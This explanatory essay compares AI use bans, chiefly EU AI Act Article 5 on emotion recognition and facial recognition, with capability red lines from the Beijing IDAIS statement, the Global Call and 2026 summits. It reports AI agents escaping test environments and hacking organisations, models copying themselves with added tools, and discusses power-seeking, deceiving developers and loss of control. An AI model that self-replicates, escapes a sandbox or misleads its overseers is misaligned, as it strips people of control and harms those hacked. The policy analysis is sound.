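# Bans on specific AI uses and red lines on dangerous AI capabilities

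## What use bans and capability red lines are

Efforts to forbid certain things in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken two main forms, use bans and capability red lines. A use ban forbids using AI for a stated purpose or in a stated setting, whatever else the system can do. A capability red line limits what an AI system may be able to do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The best-known use bans are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, while the best-known capability red lines come from statements by scientists, which are not binding.

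Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids the use of AI to infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that sells a school software to read pupils' emotions from their faces breaks the law when it makes the sale, and the school breaks the law when it switches the software on. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example. A shop that used the same software on its customers would fall outside this ban, though other duties in the Act might still apply.

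Suppose a laboratory finds in a test that its new model can copy itself to other computers without help. Nobody has told the model to do this outside the test, and no copy has escaped. Article 5 does not cover this case, and the Act excludes research and testing before release, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But the laboratory would have crossed a red line that a group of Chinese and Western scientists set in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without express human approval and help. The ability alone is a breach, so someone has to run the right test to detect it, whereas an inspector could detect the school's breach by visiting a classroom.

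### Models, systems and the people behind them

A ban or red line can apply to an AI model, system or application. A model is the trained part that turns an input into an output. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. A system is a model plus what it needs to do a job, such as an interface, standing instructions, a camera feed or permission to run commands on a computer. An application is a system used for one purpose in one setting. The same model might be used in a homework tutor and in software that scores how bored a pupil looks, and a use ban would apply only to the scoring software.

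The distinction between a model and the system built around it also matters for capability red lines. In a self-copying experiment that BGR described, the language models copied themselves only with tools and instructions that the researchers had added. Whether a model can copy itself therefore depends on the tools it is given, and a limit on models could allow a system that a limit on systems would prohibit.

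A developer builds the model or system. The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops one, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses it, such as a police force, an employer or a school. The Act excludes people who use AI for private purposes. Often there is a third party between the developer and the deployer. For example, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software firm uses it to build an emotion reader, and a school buys the emotion reader. The Act calls the software firm a downstream provider.

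Use bans can bind both providers and deployers. Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act cover selling and supplying a system as well as using it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines extend the article to general-purpose AI systems, though they refer to the systems and not the underlying models. Under the guidelines, providers should also keep off the market any system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the bans.

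### Four rules that share a name

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from different uses of the phrase "red line". The Future of Privacy Forum applies it to the bans in Article 5. So does the rights group Global Partners Digital (2026), whose examples include predictive policing (using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it) and social scoring. The AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used it for a point in AI development that triggers a large response from companies or governments. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes loss of control, nuclear and biological threats, and "human rights & justice" in a single list of red-line domains.

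Use bans and capability red lines cover at least four different kinds of rule. The table shows a version of each for the same danger, an AI system that spreads copies of itself.

| Kind of rule | What it would say about self-copying | Who must comply | When the breach happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | No one may use AI to plant copies of a system on other people's computers | Whoever uses the system, and often whoever supplies it for that purpose | When someone uses or supplies it for that purpose |
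| Capability red line | No AI system may be able to copy itself without human help | The developer | When the system has the ability, even if it never copies itself |
| Behaviour red line | No AI system may copy itself without permission | Chiefly the developer, who has to design the system so that it will not | When the system makes a copy |
| Capability threshold | If a system can copy itself, its developer must add stated safeguards, delay release or halt | The developer | When the developer carries on without doing so |

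A model that can copy itself but reliably refuses to would cross the capability red line but not the behaviour red line. Much of the dispute is about whether a model's refusals can be relied on, because people keep finding prompts that get round them.

Real documents do not always separate capabilities from behaviours as clearly as the table does. The Beijing statement says that no system should "be able to" copy itself or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, which limits capability. On power-seeking, it says that no system should "take actions" to unduly increase its influence, which limits behaviour. A summary of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes both as bans on developing systems that *can* do these things. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy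 site, recognises only red lines on uses and behaviours, yet one of its "behaviour" examples limits capability by requiring systems to be unable to conduct public surveillance. A developer could comply with a limit on behaviour by training a model to decline, but a limit on capability would require making sure that the model lacks the ability, which is probably much harder.

Companies have adopted red lines in the form of capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed voluntary safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks in which a stated level of capability triggers a response, such as a pause in deployment or tighter security, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts. A threshold need not forbid anything. A developer whose model passes it may be free to proceed once the safeguards are in place, so a company can have thresholds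 for dangerous capabilities and still build systems with those capabilities.

### The World Economic Forum's three tests

The World Economic Forum article *AI red lines* most clearly states the split between uses and behaviours. It was written by nine members of one of the Forum's expert councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and presents their view rather than the Forum's. An unacceptable use is something a person does with AI, while an unacceptable behaviour is something an AI system must not do, whether or not a person asked for it. The article gives the example of an AI agent that spies on people through webcams because this would help it with a legitimate request. No person in that case has chosen a forbidden purpose, so there might be nobody to blame under a use ban.

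They expect limits on use and limits on behaviour to need different enforcement. Limits on use would work like most laws on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. Limits on behaviour could also impose design requirements before release, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

The council members then propose three properties that a workable red line would ideally have:

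- Clarity: the rule defines the behaviour well enough for someone to measure it.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm, and society plainly regards it as out of bounds.
- Universality: the rule holds across contexts, places and times.

They add that compliance should take real engineering effort, well beyond a filter on the system's outputs.

Several of their own candidate red lines fail to meet the criteria, as they acknowledge. A rule against advising on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intent and existing knowledge. Rules against defamation and discrimination are hard to apply universally, because the law on both differs from country to country.

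The tests were designed for behaviours and fit use bans badly. The ban on emotion reading is deliberately not universal. It applies in classrooms but not in clinics, because a practice can be tolerable in one setting and intolerable in another where, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains, one side holds power over the other. A low score on universality is therefore not a serious flaw in a use ban. Clarity is a fairer test of both use bans and red lines.

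### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 now lists ten practices. In plain words, and leaving out most of the conditions, they are:

- manipulating people, through subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, into decisions likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to steer them into significant harm;
- making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
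- making child sexual abuse material;
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, with the result that they suffer unjustified treatment or treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras;
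- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by their faces or other bodily data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or belief, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identifying people at a distance, in real time and in public places, for law enforcement, outside three narrow purposes such as the search for a missing person.

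Each ban has several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them, so a list this short makes the bans look broader than they are.

Every entry names a practice, not a technology, a point that the Future of Privacy Forum puts first among its conclusions. The last ban covers police who match faces against live video from a street, but not police who run the same software on a recording from last month, which the Act regulates in other ways. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the bans on intimate images and child abuse material, states that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Even so, those two bans partly concern capability, because a provider can break them by releasing a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, even if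 nobody intended it for that purpose. A rule that depends both on what a system can do and on its purpose, use or safeguards is a mixed prohibition.

### From 2019 to December 2026

Use bans have the longer history. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, and a few other American cities soon did the same. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that called for an end to the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Capability limits gained international attention in 2024, with the Beijing statement in March and the Seoul summit in May. The EU's AI Act entered into force that August. Its first eight bans applied from 2 February 2025, and national authorities could enforce them from 2 August. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The EU's law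 amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The new bans in that law apply from 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

Lawmakers still ban uses far more often than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed laws, guidance and strategies in places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. It found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with a system as on what a system can do. These governments have more power over users than over laboratories abroad, and they may have written the rules they were in a position to write, so the difference is not evidence that use bans work better.

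### Three questions for the comparison

Both kinds of rule can be hard to define. A use ban has to distinguish prohibited purposes from permitted ones. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, software that detects a worker's anger is illegal but software that detects fatigue is not, so someone has to decide whether software may detect that a pupil looks listless. Capability red lines are hard to make precise while keeping them relevant. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the danger that prompted it. For example, a score on a particular test is easy to write into a rule, but it is not the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

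Schwab and colleagues argue that the target of a prohibition determines what kind of checking it needs. A ban on a use requires policing conduct, while a ban on a capability requires evaluating the model before release. A ban on an outcome, which forbids a harmful result however it came about, depends on incident reports and liability. An investigator who suspects a banned use needs access to the place where the system is used, such as a school or police station. Checking for a banned capability requires access to the model and a test good enough that failing to find the capability is evidence that the model lacks it. The Beijing signatories would put the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red line.

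Breaches of Article 5 of the EU AI Act carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the first bans took effect, however, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under them. The Beijing statement has no penalties. It proposes denying global market access to countries whose domestic rules fall short of a common standard, which would require an agreement among governments that does not yet exist.

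## The case for banning particular uses

Supporters of use bans argue that a system does not work but officials and employers trust it anyway, or that it would do more harm if it worked. They often make both arguments. According to Reason (2021), a coalition of rights groups did so in 2021, saying that facial recognition was much worse at identifying black and brown people and that it gave more power to police forces with a long record of discrimination. Better technology would reduce the errors but make the concern about police power more pressing.

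### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI tend to assume products work as advertised, and that people debate whether a tool is fair or transparent before anyone has checked that it does its job. The researchers selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a public database of more than 800 AI controversies. In each case, the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and they sorted these failures by cause.

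Many of the harms were failures of engineering. In 2015 the company behind an English test in Britain used voice recognition to look for foreign students who had sent someone else to sit the exam. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it could not check these results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 per cent. Of the 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won.

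Raji and colleagues distinguish failures that a better design might have prevented from "impossible tasks", which no engineering can make work. These impossible tasks are the best candidates for a ban. Some are impossible in concept. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University claimed to infer criminality from photographs of faces, although nothing plausible connects the two. Raji and colleagues cite critics who say much the same of emotion recognition. Other tasks, such as predictive policing, are impossible in practice. Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which nobody has because victims report crime unevenly and police record more of it where they patrol.

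When a product does not work, lawmakers have no benefits to weigh against its harms, so people who disagree about the value of privacy can still agree to take it off the market. But Raji and colleagues mostly propose using existing consumer law, such as action against deceptive advertising and suits over defective products, rather than new bans. They concede that claims that a task is impossible can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds. They also selected cases of failure, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how common failure is.

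*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further but addresses a narrower set of uses. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not software that sends patrols to particular streets, because that software makes no decision about individuals.

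They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems and tested each against seven objections. Several of these would survive a more accurate model:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.
- Developers predict what they can measure. One American health tool used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their needs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little.
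- The training data may come from somewhere else. Some courts used a pre-trial risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data, and so detained too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple formula with two facts did nearly as well.

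The other objections concern unequal error rates between groups, people gaming the system and the difficulty of appealing decisions. Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems. Much of the evidence is partial, which they attribute to secretive developers and a shortage of research.

They ask for a presumption against such systems, which is weaker than a ban. Developers would have to answer 27 questions, and those without satisfactory answers could not go ahead. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would have little to justify. Developers would have more to justify when the consequences are severe, when the person cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a penalty rather than granting an opportunity. All three conditions apply to decisions about detaining a defendant before trial.

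### Systems that would be worse if they worked

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog want to ban police use of facial recognition outright. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement From Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), they describe wrongful arrests, but their central argument does not depend on those arrests. They think an accurate system might be more dangerous than a faulty one, because people in power would want to use it more often.

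They reject the comparison with fingerprints. Police can photograph a face from far away, in bulk and without the person's knowledge, and anyone who covers their face looks suspicious. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs at the time but held only 145 million fingerprint records. Police could therefore use a network of cameras to identify who attended a protest or a mosque, and people who know this may stay at home. Police could also use trivial offences as a pretext for pursuing journalists and other critics. These harms can occur even when the technology makes no mistakes. The Algorithmic Justice League, in *Facial Recognition Technology*, likewise holds that the risks of face surveillance grow as the technology becomes more accurate.

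In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Luke Stark (2019), then a researcher at Microsoft, makes a different objection, which applies however accurate the technology is. He argues that the fundamental problem is attaching numbers to faces at all. To compare faces, software has to reduce them to measurements and sort them. In his view, this repeats the methods officials and scientists once used to divide people into races, so even a technically perfect system would be "irredeemably discriminatory". He compares the technology to plutonium, which has a few specialised uses, such as powering space probes, and is too toxic for anything else.

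Stark's claim is harder to accept. Software can check whether a face belongs to a phone's owner without assigning the owner to a race, and he does not quite explain why measuring a face must always lead to ranking it. His second argument needs much less theory. He asks why anyone would accept such risks to confirm an identity when other methods work equally well.

### Why critics reject accuracy standards and human review

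If the problem is errors, lawmakers could set a minimum standard of accuracy or require a person to check each result. Both are milder than a ban, but critics doubt that either would work.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that the vast majority of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. Requiring human oversight therefore gives agencies a false sense of security and makes vendors less accountable for the harm their algorithms cause.

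Experiments on matching faces and fingerprints support much of this. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early study in which volunteers compared pairs of faces beside labels from a fictitious algorithm. The labels were right in 60 per cent of trials, wrong in 20 per cent and unresolved in the rest. Volunteers did worse when the label was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts a test showing that trained examiners are also susceptible. Researchers shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. The way a system presents its answer also affects people's judgements. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition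 assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people who saw only a yes-or-no decision tended to answer "match" and were over-confident about difficult pairs.

Human reviewers can also defer too little. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier work in which people often overruled a face-matching system when it was right and missed its mistakes. The teams did worse than the simulated system would have done alone, and in the newer study, participants who trusted the system more gained more from it. These findings weaken the case for human review as a safeguard, but they don't clearly strengthen the case for a ban, since a vendor could cite them as a reason to remove the human.

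A different weakness of accuracy standards is that a laboratory test cannot control how people use the product. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching service on members of Congress at its default setting, and the service falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a much stricter setting. According to Raji and colleagues, at least one police customer had not known to change the default. They also cite records of the Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches in one year.

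Published figures can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a health software company. Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool before an outside study measured 0.63. A rule that relied on the developer's own tests would have allowed the tool. Fairness tests carry a similar danger, because a company whose product passes a narrow statistical test can advertise it as fair, which most people take to mean much more than passing that test.

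People harmed by these systems also struggle to challenge them. Reason reported that American police often conceal their use of facial recognition, so defendants cannot question the match. None of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision. Wang and colleagues also point to the Netherlands, where an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data, and the cabinet eventually resigned.

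A legislature could require explanations and appeals, but Wang and colleagues argue that real appeals take staff, disclosure and time, which would use up the savings that made the system attractive. Their argument is persuasive for welfare or hiring software, which organisations buy to cut costs, but less so for facial recognition, which police buy to find people they could not otherwise find.

### What campaigners ask for

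In July 2026, just before the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Global Partners Digital called for bans only where harm is inherent in a system's purpose and no safeguard is enough. It would address other harms through better design and oversight. Its candidates for a ban include biometric mass surveillance and systems built to manipulate people. It argues that these bans would create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires any restriction on rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It wants governments to commit to the bans, help define their scope and pay for the monitoring needed to enforce them.

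The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US-based network of policy experts and rights advocates, has compared AI bans to ordinary product safety rules. Writing for the center in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) wrote that American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths and later banned powdered medical gloves. They wanted Congress to look more closely at proposals to ban unsafe AI. They also argued that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can stop the project.

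The comparison with gloves works well when a safer substitute exists, as it did for hospitals. It helps less when police say they have no other way to find a suspect. The claim that a use is inherently harmful also needs different support in different cases. For predictive policing, the missing crime data might be enough. Developers keep reducing the errors in facial recognition, so those errors are not inherent, and a permanent ban has to be based on what police could do with a system that works.

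### What happens when the systems improve

The main objection to the case as a whole is that the argument that the technology fails conflicts with the argument that its success would be worse. Many modern face-matching systems are more than 99.9 per cent accurate, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Each such improvement removes some of the evidence of failure, and a critic who then argues that success is worse seems to hold a position that no test result could count against. Raji and colleagues themselves warn against fears of AI that works too well, because these fears assume that it works and can repeat the industry's hype.

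Critics can reply that the two arguments mostly apply to different systems. Software meant to detect criminality from a face will never work, so it will not become too powerful. Facial recognition works well and will probably improve, so the relevant argument against it is the one about power. Supporters can base a ban on either argument as long as they say which one they are using.

When a single system is used at scale, the objection that it makes mistakes and the objection that it gives the police too much power can both hold. Suppose that facial recognition cameras wrongly flag one face in every thousand. In a crowd of 50,000, they would produce about 50 false alerts, each of which could lead to a wrongful stop, while still letting the police identify nearly everyone else.

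This reply works, but it does not support a permanent ban. A legislature that bans facial recognition because of its error rate will lose its reason as the error rate falls. Wrongful arrests can justify a moratorium until the technology improves, but anyone who wants a permanent ban has to persuade people who would accept an accurate system, which is politically harder.

### Missing children and other good uses

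A ban also gives up whatever good the technology does. Common Dreams (2021) reported that when Congress held a hearing on police use of facial recognition that year, Jerry Nadler, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, called it a potentially important crime-fighting tool and signalled that he would not favour a full ban. The Ploughshares Monitor (2019), in *The "plutonium of AI"*, noted that some people who favour regulation over a ban cite the example of finding a missing child. This objection is serious for bans on facial recognition but weak for bans on systems that do not work, since those have few benefits to lose.

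In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, Hartzog and Selinger predicted that attractions such as finding missing people would persuade the public to accept facial recognition, which they called "a menace disguised as a gift". *Privacy Nicks* (2024) explains how growing acceptance weakens legal protection. Privacy law often relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, and people get used to being watched. Each small intrusion that the law ignores, such as a doorbell camera, lowers the standard by which courts judge the next one. Hartzog concludes in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign uses can start this process and that only prohibition will stop it.

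Stark is a little more permissive. He would consider allowing devices that help visually impaired people, if they were controlled as strictly as medical products, but not face filters on phones, because he thinks they accustom people to surveillance.

A simpler reply, which does not depend on predicting how attitudes will change, is that a live system has to scan every face in a crowd to find one child. A city that wants this service has to install the whole surveillance network, and after that only a rule, which may not last, prevents the police from searching for someone else. The EU relies on such a rule in Article 5, which lets police identify faces in real time to search for missing people. Hartzog and Selinger will have been right to allow no exceptions if governments keep adding to this one, but the argument for a total ban will look weaker if the exception stays narrow for many years.

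## The case for red lines on dangerous capabilities

Supporters of capability red lines worry about mistakes that nobody could reverse, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has spread beyond human control. By contrast, a city that regrets installing face-recognition cameras can take them down. Supporters argue that governments have to prevent the first irreversible mistake, and that bans on particular uses are the wrong tool because much of the danger lies in the model itself.

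### Why a ban on misuse might not be enough

Governments often learn to regulate a dangerous product by watching it hurt people, as American regulators did with lawn darts. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the press release that launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned about AI that "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". Nobody can recall a virus after it has infected thousands of people, and it might be just as hard to recall an AI system that has copied itself onto thousands of computers.

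A general-purpose model that helps a biologist design a vaccine might also help someone else design a pathogen, and its developer does not know in advance who will ask. An international treaty has outlawed biological weapons since 1975, so a ban on using AI to make them would add little. Supporters of red lines conclude that training determines how dangerous a model is, and that the rule should apply to the developer.

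This is only partly true. Tools added after training can give a model new abilities, as in the self-copying experiment, while filters and refusals limit what users can get from it. But refusals protect much less once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people can then alter the model to stop it refusing. The AI companies that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledged this risk.

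Sometimes an AI system does harm that no user asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A ban on using AI for hacking fits these cases badly if no person chose the target. However, a government could hold the developers liable or require them to prevent such behaviour. The hacks are therefore a good reason to regulate developers, but they do not show that regulation must forbid the ability to hack.

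Supporters also argue that punishment would come too late. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, and a fine would not deter a terrorist who wanted to cause one. The threat of prison could make executives more careful beforehand, but penalties are a poor substitute for prevention when nobody can repair the damage.

The two most important of these claims are that the harm is irreversible, which is the reason to act early, and that models are general-purpose, which is the reason to act on the model itself. The claim that punishment comes too late adds little, since it is true mainly because the harm is irreversible. Even the two stronger claims support only prevention, and a developer might prevent a catastrophe with good safeguards while keeping the dangerous ability. To justify forbidding the ability, supporters must also show that developers cannot reliably control a system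 that has it.

The hacks of 2026 are evidence for this, because they happened during tests, when the companies should have been watching most closely. But none of them did irreversible harm, so they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The argument needs some estimate of that likelihood, because people can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any technology. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent. This is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases. Still, even a tenth of that risk would be far greater than regulators accept from aircraft or nuclear power stations.

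### What the scientists agreed in Beijing

The first prominent list of capability red lines came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, took part alongside Chinese and Western specialists in governance. They proposed five limits, which they called "non-exhaustive". IDAIS published the wording of the first three below, and Silicon UK reported the other two:

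- No system may have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction".
- No system should be able to "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
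- No system should be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

The other limits depend on the limit on deception, because a developer cannot rely on a test if the model can hide its abilities. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the rules. The limit on self-improvement also has a large exception. A laboratory could let AI do most of the work of building its successor and still comply, as long as people approved the work and helped with it.

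On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, described "remarkable agreement". The organisers chose the guests and wrote the summary, so this is weak evidence about what governments would accept. The meeting does show that leading scientists from rival countries could agree on a text.

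IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came from a later meeting in the same series, again puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy their national authorities about the systems they "develop or deploy". Because this wording includes development, it would cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where much of the work on self-improvement would probably happen.

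### From Seoul to the Global Call

Two months after the Beijing meeting, AI companies made a weaker promise at the Seoul summit. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was an attempt to turn these voluntary promises into an international agreement. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*,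 now lists more than 300 prominent signatories, along with over 90 organisations.

The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers chose an early deadline because they expected effective action to become harder with time. They cited forecasts, published with Google DeepMind's safety evaluations in 2024, that AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

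Signatories did not have to agree on any particular red line. Many of the organisers' examples are use bans, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for social scoring. Their examples of limits on "behaviours" are closer to the Beijing list, but they vary in reach. The limit on self-replication would forbid companies to develop systems capable of it. The limit on weapons of mass destruction would forbid only the deployment of systems that help to make them, so a laboratory could apparently build such a system and keep it. Leaving the list open probably made the call easier to sign, but it left the hardest decisions to diplomats.

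The organisers report some convergence since then. They held six workshops in five countries, and say that the same six domains came up at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

They describe these results as independent, which seems too strong because the same campaign convened all the workshops. For one of the workshops, the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society published a slightly different list of seven domains, including AI control of critical infrastructure and "human rights & justice". It cautioned that the specific red lines participants discussed did not have everyone's support.

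### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

A year after the Global Call, many governments were paying attention to its supporters. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones. The published text had 22 signatories: 18 heads of state or government, three foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission. Other leaders could still sign.

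These leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under this proposal, if a company built a dangerous system, states would meet and decide what to do. The leaders did not forbid any capability or say where the thresholds should lie. Their call was not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not represented, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

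On 24 September Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, welcomed the week's speeches at the UN and asked for stronger measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he called for every country to halt development of "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same. He also wanted licences for developers, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

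Four days later his colleague Mark Brakel made a milder demand. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. This limit would restrict how laboratories use the systems they have and would end if the research succeeded, whereas Aguirre wanted to halt development of the capability itself and gave no date or condition for lifting the halt. Employees of several AI companies had raised the same danger in July. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026).

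Governments moved towards more testing instead. The Paris declaration of 9 November committed its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control. The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. President Macron later counted 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, which had helped to organise the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth.

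Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, effectively accepted a later date by asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). About five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, there was no international agreement on capability red lines. The organisers had also suggested more modest goals for the end of 2026, either a UN resolution welcoming red lines or a joint statement by ministers to open treaty negotiations. Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration opened such negotiations.

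American opposition is a large part of the explanation. In September President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Testing is also easier to agree on, because governments can promise to test models without deciding which results would be unacceptable. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but that agreement limits a use of AI and leaves both countries free to build systems with any capabilities.

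### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. They would lift the ban only if there were broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support.

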